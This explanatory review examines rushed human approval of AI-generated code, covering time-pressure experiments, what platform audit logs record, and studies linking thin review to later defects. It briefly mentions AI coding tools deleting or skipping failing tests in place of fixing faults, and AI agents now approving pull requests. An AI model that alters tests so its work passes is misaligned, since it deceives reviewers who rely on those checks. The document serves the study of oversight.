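# Human approval of AI-generated code: what is known about rushed sign-offs and how audit logs can detect them

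## What is an approval gate, and what does it record?

In code review, a programmer examines a colleague's change to software before it takes effect. Many teams enforce this with an approval gate, a rule that nobody can merge a change into the shared code, or deploy it to the live system, until a named person has approved it. The rule dates from a time when people wrote the code, but AI systems now write a large and growing part of it. The approver may be hurried, tired or used to approving, and an approval looks the same whether or not they read the change. Most research on hurried reviewing concerns human-written code or other professions. Direct evidence on AI-generated code dates mostly from 2025 and 2026 and is limited in some areas.

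In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a year, lines of code per change at Meta rose by 105.9% and changes per developer by 51%. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in changes per developer, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

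Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports on the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits from that finding. But Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for senior engineers, heard much the same from engineering directors in early 2026.

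### What the gate is for

The oldest purpose of code review is catching defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which used trained moderators, checklists and meetings. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began. That figure does not apply to current reviews, because teams have since dropped most of the procedure to work faster. Lawrence Votta later found that inspectors identified most defects while preparing alone, rather than in the meeting. Today, that individual reading is also the step that leaves the least evidence.

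A gate also makes a person answerable for the change, but opinions differ on who that person is when AI is involved. The LeadDev survey included a case in which one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% the person who approved it.

Some gates exist because outside rules require a second person. To comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting by listed companies, many firms do not let one person both write and release a change to a financial system. Meta (2022) wrote that every change needed a review "without exception". By 2026 its automated pipeline had merged more than 331,000 changes, some without human review, but Adams and colleagues list code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley among the areas the pipeline may not change.

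### One hotfix, step by step

Suppose an online shop's checkout page starts failing at 01:40 on a Tuesday. The on-call engineer, whose turn it is to answer alarms, needs a hotfix, an urgent, unplanned change to software already in use. The shop keeps its code on the hosting platform GitHub, and she asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to fix the fault. The agent works in its own temporary environment. According to GitHub's documentation, it can run automated tests and linters (programs that flag suspect code) there before submitting its changes. At 01:52 it opens a pull request, a set of code changes proposed for review, and asks the engineer to review it. She reads the changes as a diff, which shows the fourteen lines added or removed.

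The shop's own tests have not started yet. By default, a person must first click "Approve and run workflows", because the workflows that run the tests may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to inspect the change before that click. This approval only starts the tests and does not add the change to the codebase. Administrators have been able to turn the step off since March 2026, when GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) offered the option to teams that want faster iteration "despite the risks". The engineer clicks at 01:54, one test fails, and she comments to ask the agent to correct the code. The agent pushes a second version at 02:05, and after another click, every test passes by 02:10.

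Code that passes its tests can still have problems. In its guide to reviewing AI-generated code, GitHub recommends running tests and static analysis first, then checking whether the code solves the right problem, whether newly added packages exist, and whether the AI tool deleted or skipped a failing test instead of fixing the fault. Someone has to read the second version's diff to rule out that last possibility.

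The engineer cannot merge the change on her own approval. GitHub lets whoever asked Copilot for a pull request approve it, but does not count that approval toward the required number, so someone else must approve it. Otherwise, one person could ask an agent for code, approve it, and satisfy a two-person rule alone. She requests a review from a colleague at 02:11. He approves at 02:13, she merges the change into the shared code a minute later, and it is deployed to the live servers at 02:20.

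His approval is rushed, meaning that he gave it under time pressure, whether or not he read the code. The review latency, which is the time from the opening of the pull request to the review, is 21 minutes, and tests and corrections took up most of it.

The second reviewer no longer has to be human. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot can submit an approval that counts toward the requirement. The feature is in preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain parts of the code. A repository that requires one approval and accepts Copilot's no longer has an approval gate in the sense used here.

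### The emergency route

If the colleague had been asleep, the shop would have needed another way to merge the change. Teams commonly allow one for emergencies. They may accept one approval instead of the usual two, or let an administrator merge immediately and have someone review the change in the morning. Under the second arrangement, review no longer holds back the change. A reviewer can still find a fault and ask for a reversal, but customers will already have been running the code.

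Some of these shortcuts leave clearer records than others. If a reviewer signs after the merge, the order of the two timestamps shows this. If an administrator overrides a rule on GitHub, the platform logs the override as a separate event, with fields for the reasons and the rules overridden. Panther's *GitHub Audit logs queries*, part of the security vendor's documentation, notes that the log does not state explicitly what the person did during the bypass, and provides a search for that person's other events around that time. An administrator can also lower the required number of approvals, merge, and raise it again. Each change to the setting is logged, but an auditor who looks only at pull requests would miss it.

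On GitLab, a change that violates a security policy can be merged either because a person approved it or because the policy was set to let changes through. The plan in *Implement audit events related to security policy violations in merge requests* called for treating the two cases separately. Auditors need this distinction because only the first case involves a reviewer whose attention is in question.

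### What the platforms record

Together, these entries make up the admission log, the record of which changes were admitted, when, with whose approval and after which events. Its contents depend on the platform. The table lists the main events from GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, GitLab's *Audit event types* and the event stream of Gerrit, an open-source review system. GitLab calls a pull request a merge request; Gerrit calls it a change, and each version of it a patch set.

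| Event | GitHub | GitLab | Gerrit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | Recorded | Streamed only | Recorded as a new patch set |
| New version pushed | Not among the pull-request events, apart from rebases | Streamed only, as a Git operation | Recorded as a new patch set |
| Review requested | Recorded | No event in the code-review categories | Recorded as "reviewer added" |
| Comment | Recorded | No event in the code-review categories | Recorded |
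| Approval | Recorded as "review submitted", without the verdict | Streamed only | Recorded as a vote attached to a comment |
| Merge | Recorded | Saved | Recorded |
| Rule bypassed | Recorded as an override | Saved, under several event types | No event in the stream |

"Streamed only" means that GitLab sends the event to an outside destination, if the customer has set one up, and keeps no copy in its own audit database. Streaming requires GitLab's Ultimate subscription. A customer without Ultimate has a saved audit event for the merge but not for the approval that allowed it, although the merge request still shows who approved it. GitLab does save events for the approval and start of a deployment to a protected environment.

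GitHub's audit log entry for a submitted review has no field for the verdict, so an approval and a request for changes look alike in the log. An auditor can use the review's identifier, which is in the entry, to look up the verdict in the pull request. The entry also has a field that marks whether an agent submitted the review. Anyone studying human approvals has to filter on that field now that Copilot can approve. Gerrit's stream comes with a warning that any field may be missing from a message, and it runs in real time, so a team has to capture it as it happens.

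None of the three records an event when someone reads a diff. Gerrit's closest equivalent is a "reviewed" checkbox beside each file, but according to Gerrit's *Review UI Overview*, users can set the box to tick itself whenever they view the file. Nobody else can see a user's ticks, according to an old comment on Wikimedia's issue tracker. In 2026 GitLab added an event for viewing a file, to help security teams find suspicious access. According to GitLab's *Adding read events for Web UI and API access*, the event is recorded when someone opens the page that displays a file in the repository. Reviewers normally read the diff on a different page, the one for the merge request.

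A company that builds its own tools can also record how long reviewers look at a change. When Meta tried to speed up reviews, it worried about encouraging reviewers to approve without looking, so it tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change. This measure can show that nobody looked at the code, but not that a reviewer who did look understood it.

A reviewer may also try the change on their own machine, discuss it by phone, or already know the affected code thoroughly, and the platform records none of this. The log can set an upper limit on the time available for review. The colleague had at most eight minutes with the final version, from the push at 02:05 to the approval at 02:13, but the log doesn't record what he did in that time.

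### Three approvals behind one log entry

The entry at 02:13 could record at least three different events. The colleague may have approved the change without opening the diff, relying on the passing tests and the engineer's reputation. A rubber stamp is an approval like this one, given without an inspection that could have led to refusal. Scrolling through all fourteen lines with the decision already made would also be a rubber stamp, because nothing in the diff could have changed the outcome.

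He may instead have read the fourteen lines in two minutes, checked that the failing test was still in place, and been willing to reject the change. That would be a rushed but real review, which is plausible for a change this short but not for one of fourteen hundred lines.

Or he may have been on the phone with the engineer since 01:45, worked out the fix with her, and followed both versions as they came in. In that case, his click completes a review that took place before the request. He would know the change better than most reviewers do, but he would also be less independent because he helped choose the solution.

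The act of approving a change reveals little about how carefully someone reviewed it. In Gerrit, for example, a "quick approve" button appears at the top of the screen when a change needs only one more approval and the user may give it. A reviewer can approve the change with one click, whether they have spent an hour on the diff or never opened it.

Reviewers can rubber-stamp code even without time pressure, and two psychological mechanisms could explain why. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Habituation is a decline in attention after many repetitions of the same uneventful task, such as approving one harmless pull request after another.

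Many reviews probably fall between an empty approval and a full inspection. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Only 26% were very confident that they understand such code as thoroughly as human-written code. Another 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. A review by someone in that last group adds little beyond the tests themselves. Few teams could measure the consequences, since only 22% of respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, which are faults that pass review and are found later.

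## Does time pressure make reviewers miss more?

Time pressure probably makes reviewers miss more, mainly because they spend less time looking. Experiments on related tasks support this, but the one closest to code review was inconclusive, and none used AI-generated code. Moderate pressure does not seem to make people much worse at spotting a fault while they are looking for it.

### Defects found and defects found per hour

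Researchers measure a reviewer's effectiveness, which is the number or share of existing defects the reviewer finds, and efficiency, which is the number found per hour. Time pressure can lower effectiveness while raising efficiency.

Suppose a change contains ten defects. A reviewer under no time pressure reads it for an hour and finds six, while a colleague with a release waiting reads it for 20 minutes and finds three. The colleague is more efficient, finding nine defects per hour against six, but only half as effective, and misses seven defects instead of four.

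Reviewers under time pressure can find more defects per hour because the easy defects tend to turn up early. *More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) cites inspection data from Biffl and Halling in which a single inspector found 18% of the defects in four hours and 21% in six. An inspector who stopped after four hours would therefore have found more defects per hour but fewer in total.

Effectiveness matters more than efficiency at an approval gate, because a change usually passes through once and whatever the reviewer misses goes into use. A manager with a large backlog and few staff might still reasonably care most about efficiency.

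### What happened when researchers applied pressure

In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) studied 54 software engineering students at Aalto University in Finland. The students reviewed requirements (written descriptions of what a program should do) and wrote test cases from them. One session used requirements for a cash machine, and the other used requirements for a web shop. Forty-three students attended both sessions and worked under time pressure in only one, which gave 97 results in all.

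The researchers created time pressure by multiplying a student's points by 1.8 for finishing in 5 minutes, by 1 for finishing in 45 minutes and by 0.2 for finishing in 85 minutes. The incentive was mild, because only 3.6% of the course points were at stake.

Mäntylä and Itkonen had earlier set a much tighter time limit for manual testing, in which people try out a running program to find faults. They gave 79 students two hours to test part of a text editor that contained 24 defects planted on purpose, as well as real ones. The following year, 51 other students tested the same features with no time limit and took 9.87 hours on average.

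| Average per person | Without time pressure | With time pressure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review, defects found | 4.77 | 4.32 | 0.342 |
| Requirements review, defects per hour | 4.32 | 5.90 | 0.002 |
| Manual testing, defects found | 11.28 | 7.58 | below 0.001 |
| Manual testing, defects per hour | 1.14 | 3.79 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if time pressure had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (*Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, 2019) calculated the p-values for manual testing from the raw data because the original paper reported none.

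In the requirements review, students under time pressure found about 9% fewer defects. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three, and the results are compatible with anything from a medium-sized fall to a small rise, so the experiment does not establish that pressure reduces detection or that it is harmless. When the researchers also accounted for which document the students had reviewed, the p-value dropped to 0.068. They did not weight defects by severity, so a trivial omission counted as much as a dangerous one.

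Students who spent longer found more defects, but feeling more hurried was not associated with finding fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that pressure reduces detection only by reducing the time spent. That conclusion rests on exploratory correlations. If it is right, a reviewer who feels rushed but still takes the full time should do about as well as a calm one.

Experience may also help reviewers under time pressure. Students who had reviewed requirements before found 5.0 defects under pressure and 4.5 without it, while students new to the task found 4.0 under pressure and 4.9 without it. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p=0.14), although studies of chess players and accountants show a similar pattern.

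The fall in manual testing was much larger, at about a third. But the students came from different years, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to the two conditions. Those with the two-hour limit worked in a supervised classroom, while the others worked on their own and reported their own hours. False reports made up 18% of the hurried testers' total, compared with 27% for the others.

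Two hurried testers together found an average of 12.07 different defects in four hours of combined work, slightly more than one unhurried tester found in almost ten hours. When reviewers' time is limited, two quick checks may therefore be more useful than one long one. The calculation assumes that the two people work separately, but a second reviewer on a pull request can often see that a colleague has already approved it.

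### How far the results carry over

Both experiments rewarded people for finding as many defects as possible. A reviewer approving code also looks for defects, but must reach one correct decision. Time pressure may do more harm on tasks that need a single right answer. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment by Topi and colleagues in which people wrote database queries under time limits. Those with less time wrote fewer correct queries and did not work faster, apparently because they had no good way to speed up.

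According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, performance improves with moderate pressure and declines when pressure becomes excessive. Mäntylä and colleagues thought their small bonus probably created close to the best level of pressure. An engineer whose company loses sales every minute is under far more pressure than a student with a few course points at stake, and may also be short of sleep.

Other studies have mostly found the same. Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on time pressure in software engineering. Among those that measured outcomes, nine found that quality fell under pressure and three found the opposite, though two of the three had p-values above 0.9 and are better read as finding no difference. Nine papers found that efficiency rose, at least up to a point, and two found that it fell. Much of this research concerns writing software rather than reviewing it. Kuutila and colleagues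 also listed the fall in the requirements experiment as a reduction because they chose not to apply a significance threshold. The original paper called that result inconclusive.

In one experiment in the review, Fehrenbacher and Smith measured how long people looked at information while choosing software to buy. Under time pressure, participants looked for less time and focused on general points over details. They were also less confident and more likely to postpone the decision. This may matter for code review, where a fault often lies in a detail, such as a reversed comparison, and postponing is hard when, for example, the checkout page is down. In the experiment, participants searched for information best when they were under time pressure and also had to write down their reasons.

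### How fast is too fast?

A team can sometimes estimate a reviewer's reading speed from its records, but not how pressured the reviewer felt. Advice about hasty review therefore often sets a limit on lines reviewed per hour. The best-known limits come from a study at Cisco by SmartBear, which sold Cisco its review tool and has since used the study to promote that tool.

*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an AgileConnection summary by the study's own team, describes ten months in which 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software. The data covered 2,500 reviews and ended in May 2006. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when a change was longer than 200 lines. The team considers 400 to 500 lines per hour the fastest sensible speed and says that someone going faster than 1,000 lines per hour is probably not looking at the code at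 all. This last claim is an interpretation, since the tool recorded time and defects but not attention.

Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, quotes the full study's finding that when reviewers went faster than 450 lines per hour, they found fewer defects per thousand lines than average in 87% of cases. The study did not measure how many defects they missed, so the 87% is not a miss rate. Conley also reports that 61% of all reviews found no defects, so at least 61% were below average regardless of speed. Fast reviews did find less than slow ones, but the 87% should be compared with that 61% rather than with half.

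Kemerer and Paulk used a better measure, the share of defects that reviewers caught. Mäntylä and Itkonen report that reviewers in that study who read fewer than 200 lines per hour caught 56% to 66% of the defects, while those who read more than 800 caught 29% to 33%. Even the slowest readers missed at least a third. The data came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers check their own code, so these reviewers started with more knowledge of the code than someone reading a colleague's or an AI agent's would.

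Neither study proves that speed caused the misses, because nobody assigned the reviewers a speed. A reviewer can read a 900-line change very quickly and find no defects because it only renames a function. Finding a defect can also slow a review down, because the reviewer stops to investigate it and write a comment. Reviewers may also go faster when the author is reliable, and reliable authors leave fewer defects to find. Studies of project histories, which compare hasty reviews with later faults, have the same problem.

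Part of the pattern is arithmetic. In the Cisco study, reviewers found roughly the same number of defects per hour whatever the size of the change. If reviewers always found 15 an hour, they would find 50 defects per thousand lines when reading 300 lines per hour, and about 17 when reading 900. The lower figure could mean that the faster reviewers missed defects, or that the code they reviewed contained fewer.

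Speed limits are also hard to apply to short changes. In the hotfix example, the colleague approved fourteen lines two minutes after the engineer asked him to. If he spent both minutes reading, his speed was 420 lines per hour, which is within the Cisco limit. But the same study recommends at least five minutes for any change, even a single line. A reviewer may spend most of the time on a short fix understanding the code around it, and a count of changed lines doesn't include that code.

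Companies can run randomised trials on real code reviews, which could separate cause from coincidence. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes one that ran for five weeks in late 2024. Reviewers in one group saw patches that an AI system had written in response to their comments, and they spent 5.5% longer looking at a change, apparently because they felt obliged to check the patch as well. The increase disappeared after the team hid the patches from reviewers by default. The trial set no deadlines, so it did not test time pressure directly. Its reported outcome was time, so it also does not show whether the extra reading caught more defects.

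### Signing for work that nobody did

Participants in the student experiments knew that researchers would count the defects they reported. A reviewer at an approval gate can save much more time by approving a change without reading it than by reading it quickly, and nobody may notice. Experiments on hurried reading do not show how often reviewers do this.

Financial auditing is a close parallel. An auditor works through a list of checks within a budget of hours and signs off on each one. Signing off on a check without completing it is called premature sign-off. As with a rushed code approval, the auditor saves time immediately, while any harm appears later, if at all.

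Auditors seem to do worse work when time is short. Mäntylä and Itkonen describe an experiment by McDaniel with 179 professional auditors, in which pressure lowered effectiveness and raised efficiency. These professionals' results resemble those of the students. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) summarises an experiment by Bowrin and King in which auditors' performance fell as pressure increased, and fell further on the more complex of two tasks. It also cites a Swedish survey by Broberg and colleagues that linked tight time budgets to lower audit quality.

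That 2017 review also linked time pressure on auditors to under-reporting of overtime, so records made under pressure may be unreliable. In questionnaires from Ireland and the United States, pressure from peers affected the ethics of auditors' decisions more than pressure from management did. A colleague waiting for an approval exerts that kind of pressure. None of these findings includes a rate of premature sign-off, so a software team cannot use them to estimate how many empty approvals to expect.

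Some evidence suggests that software teams also skip reviews when time is short. The 2019 review cites a survey of 226 people in which 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to software review, more than named any other. It also describes a model that Rahmandad and Weiss built from interviews, in which developers under pressure work harder but start to skip code reviews, tests and documentation. If this is common, time pressure may do the most harm by causing teams to skip reviews, which experiments on hurried reading would not detect.

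### Hurried review of AI-generated code

We found no experiment that put reviewers of AI-generated code under time pressure and counted what they missed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled and field studies of how AI-authored pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue and automation bias. Its own evidence is reviewers' answers to a questionnaire, which may differ from what they do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to building and running such agents, bases its discussion of time pressure on a 2024 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples.

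In the survey and interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said they felt pushed to review faster than before. Interviewees mentioned the volume of changes, the wish to unblock colleagues, and managers who expect AI to increase output. One said of code authors, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review".

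The same developers said that AI lets people submit changes they do not understand, so a change's author may be unable to answer a reviewer's questions. The reviewer then has to work out what the code is for as well as whether it is correct. That leaves less time for checking, so rushing could do more harm. Researchers could measure the effect of time pressure by giving reviewers AI-generated changes with seeded defects, assigning deadlines at random, and leaving reviewers free to approve without reading.

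## Do thinly reviewed changes fail more often?

In human-written code, thinly reviewed changes sometimes fail more often, but the link is weak and varies from one release to the next. Large files with many past faults and many occasional authors tend to break however carefully people review them, and these traits predict later faults better than any measure of review. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare AI-generated changes with human-written ones and provide little evidence about whether more review led to fewer faults.

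Flagging silent or very quick approvals in the admission log is useful only if those approvals lead to more problems than others. Researchers have looked for this link by matching old review records with later bug fixes. The main studies date from 2014 to 2021 and cover open-source projects, so they are not evidence about AI agents.

### Four measures of thin review

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied Qt, an application toolkit, and two imaging libraries, VTK and ITK. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted its post-release defects, the faults developers fixed in the six months after a release. They then used regression to estimate how defects vary with one trait of a component while holding others constant, such as its size and past defects.

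| Share of a component's changes that… | Qt 5.0 | Qt 5.1 | VTK | ITK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had a review on record | Higher share, fewer defects | No clear link | Higher share, fewer defects | No clear link |
| only the author approved | Higher share, more defects | No clear link | Too few components | No clear link |
| drew no comment from another team member | Higher share, more defects | Higher share, more defects | Too few components | Higher share, more defects |
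| someone approved at over 200 lines per hour | No clear link | Higher share, more defects | Too few components | No clear link |

For the last three measures, the researchers used only components with a recorded review for every change, which left eight of VTK's 170. Of the three, only approval without discussion had a significant link in every release they could test.

McIntosh and colleagues measure haste by the time between a change's upload and its approval. At 200 lines per hour, the fourteen-line hotfix in the earlier example needs about four minutes of review. The colleague approved it 21 minutes after the agent opened the pull request, so it would not count as hasty, even though he had received the request only two minutes before approving it. The researchers acknowledge that a reviewer can leave a change waiting and rush it later. Their measure therefore misses many hurried reviews.

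The paper's best-known finding is that low participation is associated with up to five additional defects per component. That figure comes from Qt 5.0 components in which at least 84% of changes were approved only by their own authors. But the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of 4.1 defects became five, and one of 0.1 became one. Their thresholds for "at least one defect" are therefore weaker than they sound, because any prediction above zero counts as at least one.

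A recorded review did not guarantee quality. In Qt 5.0, 87% of the components with post-release defects had a review for every change, compared with 90% of all components, so defective components were almost as likely as components overall to have been fully reviewed.

The clearest case of missing review was QtSerialPort, a group of nine defect-prone components with reviews for at most 10% of their changes. Developers had started it in an experimental area with lax rules, before Qt adopted its review tool. The lack of review may have caused its faults, but new and experimental code is also likely to have more faults regardless of review.

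### Why a replication disagreed

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) extended the study in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, adding reviewers' expertise, and again found significant links between review measures and quality. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated that analysis in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, using the original Qt data and six releases of Google's Chrome browser, but could not confirm that the review measures mattered.

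They compared models with and without the review measures by adjusted R², the share of the variation in defects that a model accounts for, with a penalty for each extra variable. Adding the review measures raised it from 0.61 to 0.62 for Qt 5.0 and from 0.64 to 0.66 for Qt 5.1, and in Chrome the difference was never more than 0.02. A team that already knows each directory's size, past defects and number of contributors would therefore gain very little from adding review measures to its defect forecast.

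The teams disagree partly because they asked different questions. McIntosh and colleagues mainly asked whether a measure had a statistically significant link with defects. Krutauz and colleagues also asked how much the measure improved the model, which can be almost nothing even when the link is significant.

The rest comes from choices about which variables to keep. Busy directories tend to have many changes, many authors, many past defects and many changes without discussion. Regression cannot reliably separate the effects of such closely related traits, so analysts drop some of them, and the choice affects which of the others look important. The original team dropped past defects from its Qt 5.0 model as redundant. Krutauz and colleagues kept them and found them to be a significant predictor. Results for hasty review also varied between releases. The original team had to drop it for Qt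 5.0, but it was one of their strongest predictors for Qt 5.1. In Chrome, it was significant in three of six releases.

To avoid these choices, Krutauz and colleagues built a Bayesian network, which shows which variables remain related once the others are known. In the network for all releases combined, only three traits were directly linked to later defects: past defects, size, and the number of minor authors, who each made fewer than 5% of a component's changes. Components with no minor authors had an 18.9% chance of a defect, compared with 69.5% for components with at least one. The review measures were linked to defects only through other traits. For example, changes without discussion were more common in files with many past defects.

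This does not show that review is useless. Krutauz and colleagues did not claim to identify causes, and they accept that individual reviews find defects. If thin review let faults through last year, those faults count as past defects this year, so adjusting for past defects hides part of the harm. Chrome also requires a review for every change, so its data cannot show what happens without review.

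The results suggest using review measures, along with past faults and size, to choose which areas of the code to examine more closely. The results cover whole directories over months, so they are weak grounds for judging a single approval.

### Lightly reviewed files and busy reviewers

Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files*, studied 24,486 individual files in Qt instead of directories. Every change to these files had been reviewed. Thongtanunam (2017) extended the work in a doctoral thesis, using eleven measures of how intensely, widely and quickly people had reviewed each change. Files that later had defects had been reviewed less closely, by fewer people and more quickly.

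The method could explain part of that gap. The researchers divided most measures by the size of the change, so a large change with an ordinary number of comments looked thinly reviewed. They also put a review in the defective group if it covered even one defective file, which is more likely for a large change.

In the thesis, reviewers also gave less scrutiny to files that had been defective in the previous release than to files that had not, and fewer people took part in those reviews, although one would expect reviewers to be more careful with previously defective files.

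*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined both the reviewers and the code at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The researchers linked 28,127 reviews from 2013 to later bug fixes and concluded that 54% of the reviews had missed a bug. They used an algorithm called SZZ, which takes the lines removed by a fix and identifies the change that last touched them as the source of the bug. The 54% figure is probably too high. In a sample of 429 changes identified this way, 39 had altered only formatting, comments or blank lines. The researchers also counted every entry in Mozilla's tracker as a bug, although some were requests for new features.

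Reviewers with more requests waiting were more likely to miss bugs, both across Mozilla and in each of the three modules that the researchers studied separately. An auditor can estimate the length of a reviewer's queue from the log, though some requests in it may be long abandoned. More experienced reviewers missed fewer bugs. But the statistical models behind these findings, which also included technical traits such as the size of the change, explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in review quality.

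Reviewers missed fewer bugs when more developers commented, but in two of the four datasets they missed bugs more often when they wrote more comments themselves. Kononenko and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who comments a lot may already be worried about the change.

### Security defects caught and missed in Chromium OS

Most of these studies don't establish whether the reviewed change contained a fault. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) addressed this in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* by studying only changes that contained a security defect. Their case-control study compared reviews that caught the defect with reviews that missed it, using data from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

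To find reviews that had caught a security defect, the team searched comments from 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words, such as "overflow" and "race". Two researchers read the 7,572 matching comments, checked the code and the author's reply, and confirmed 516 reviews that had caught a defect. To find reviews that had missed one, the team started from 239 security defects that developers had found and fixed later. They used a version of SZZ and manual checks to trace each defect to the changes that had introduced it, and found 374 reviews that had approved those changes. The two totals depend on how the team searched, so they can't be used to calculate how often Chromium OS reviews catch security defects.

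A model based on traits of the review and the code did well at separating reviews that caught their defect from those that missed it, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.914. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen review that caught its defect than to a randomly chosen one that missed it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. But Paul and colleagues report how well the model fitted these 890 reviews, and it would probably do worse on new ones. An auditor also faces a harder task, because most changes in a log contain no security defect and the auditor does not know which ones do.

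| Trait | Odds ratio for catching the defect | Contribution to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra directory in the change | 0.76 | 16.2% |
| Each earlier review by the reviewer | 0.99 | 8.6% |
| The change was a bug fix | 4.55 | 5.5% |
| Each extra review comment | 0.98 | 2.2% |
| Each extra unit of review time | 1.01 | 2.0% |

An odds ratio above 1 means the trait was associated with catching the defect, and a ratio below 1 means it was associated with missing it. Ratios close to 1 can still add up to a large effect, since some reviewers had hundreds of earlier reviews. The last column gives the percentage by which each trait reduced the model's error, and all the traits together reduced it by 47%.

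Longer reviews caught more defects, which fits the experiments on time pressure, but review time contributed little to the model. Review time also included the time the author spent fixing whatever the reviewer found, because it ran from the start of the review until the change was merged or abandoned. As with reading speed, finding defects may have made the reviews longer.

Reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss the defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may grow less careful or have less time for each review, or that finding security defects may require skills that ordinary reviewing does not teach. Another possibility is that teams send their hardest changes to their most experienced people. The Mozilla study, however, found that more experienced reviewers missed fewer defects, so an audit should not treat a long reviewing history as a warning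 sign.

Detection also depended on the kind of defect. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a reader can spot in a single line. They missed 72 of 81 cases where the program failed to check its input properly, and 62 of 65 where it used a resource after releasing it. To notice these, reviewers usually had to run the program or understand much more of the code. The search method probably exaggerates the contrast, because several of its keywords were names of functions that programmers know to be risky.

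### How risk distorts the comparison

All of these studies are subject to confounding, in which a third factor affects both the amount of review and the chance of failure. The most obvious such factor is how risky the change is. Reviewers usually spend longer on a change to the payment system than on a spelling correction, and the payment change is also more likely to cause a failure.

Suppose 20% of changes to payment code contain a serious fault, compared with 2% of changes to help pages. Reviewers read the payment changes slowly and catch half of the faults, but they approve the help page changes at a glance and catch none. As a result, 10% of the slowly reviewed changes fail, compared with 2% of the quickly approved ones. An analyst who ignored the type of code would conclude that quick approvals are five times safer, even though slow reading halved the failures in payment code.

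When risky changes attract more review, thin review looks safer than it is. If a study still finds a link between thin review and later faults, it probably underestimates that link, and finding no link does not show that thin review is harmless. Some of the odder results above fit this pattern. In Chrome 39, 18.3% of directories with fewer than ten reviews had a post-release defect, compared with 69.8% of those with 36 or more. Developers had changed the heavily reviewed directories more often, and each change could introduce a fault.

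The bias can also go the other way and make thin review look more harmful than it is. In Qt, files with a history of defects received less scrutiny than others. Where that happens, thin review is concentrated in code that was already more likely to break. A team therefore needs to check how its own reviewers treat risky code before it can tell which way its figures are biased.

Comparing changes of similar size and history in the same files removes some of the confounding, but it cannot account for factors missing from the log, such as a reviewer's hunch that something was wrong. Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2019), in *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells*, got closer to isolating the effect of review by comparing the same file before and after its review. Across 21,879 reviews in seven projects, reviews with more activity and participation were more likely to reduce code smells,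 which are signs of poor design. In 95% of the 365 improvements they checked by hand, the reviewer had asked for something else and the design improved as a side effect. This method cannot count the faults that everyone missed.

### What is known about AI-generated changes

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed pull requests that five AI coding agents wrote for popular open-source projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. Of the 4,505 merged changes that the researchers could track for 30 days, 4.5% needed a later fix, which they verified using human checks and an AI judge. In a shorter period that covered both agents and people, 3.7% of the agents' changes and 2.3% of the human ones needed a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39.

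Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared four traits visible when a change is merged. Overall, these looked almost the same whether or not the change later needed a fix. Within a repository, however, a change with ten times as many commits (saved steps in the work) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. More commits can mean that reviewers asked for more corrections, so this is another case where extra work before the merge was associated with more problems afterward, probably because the change was difficult.

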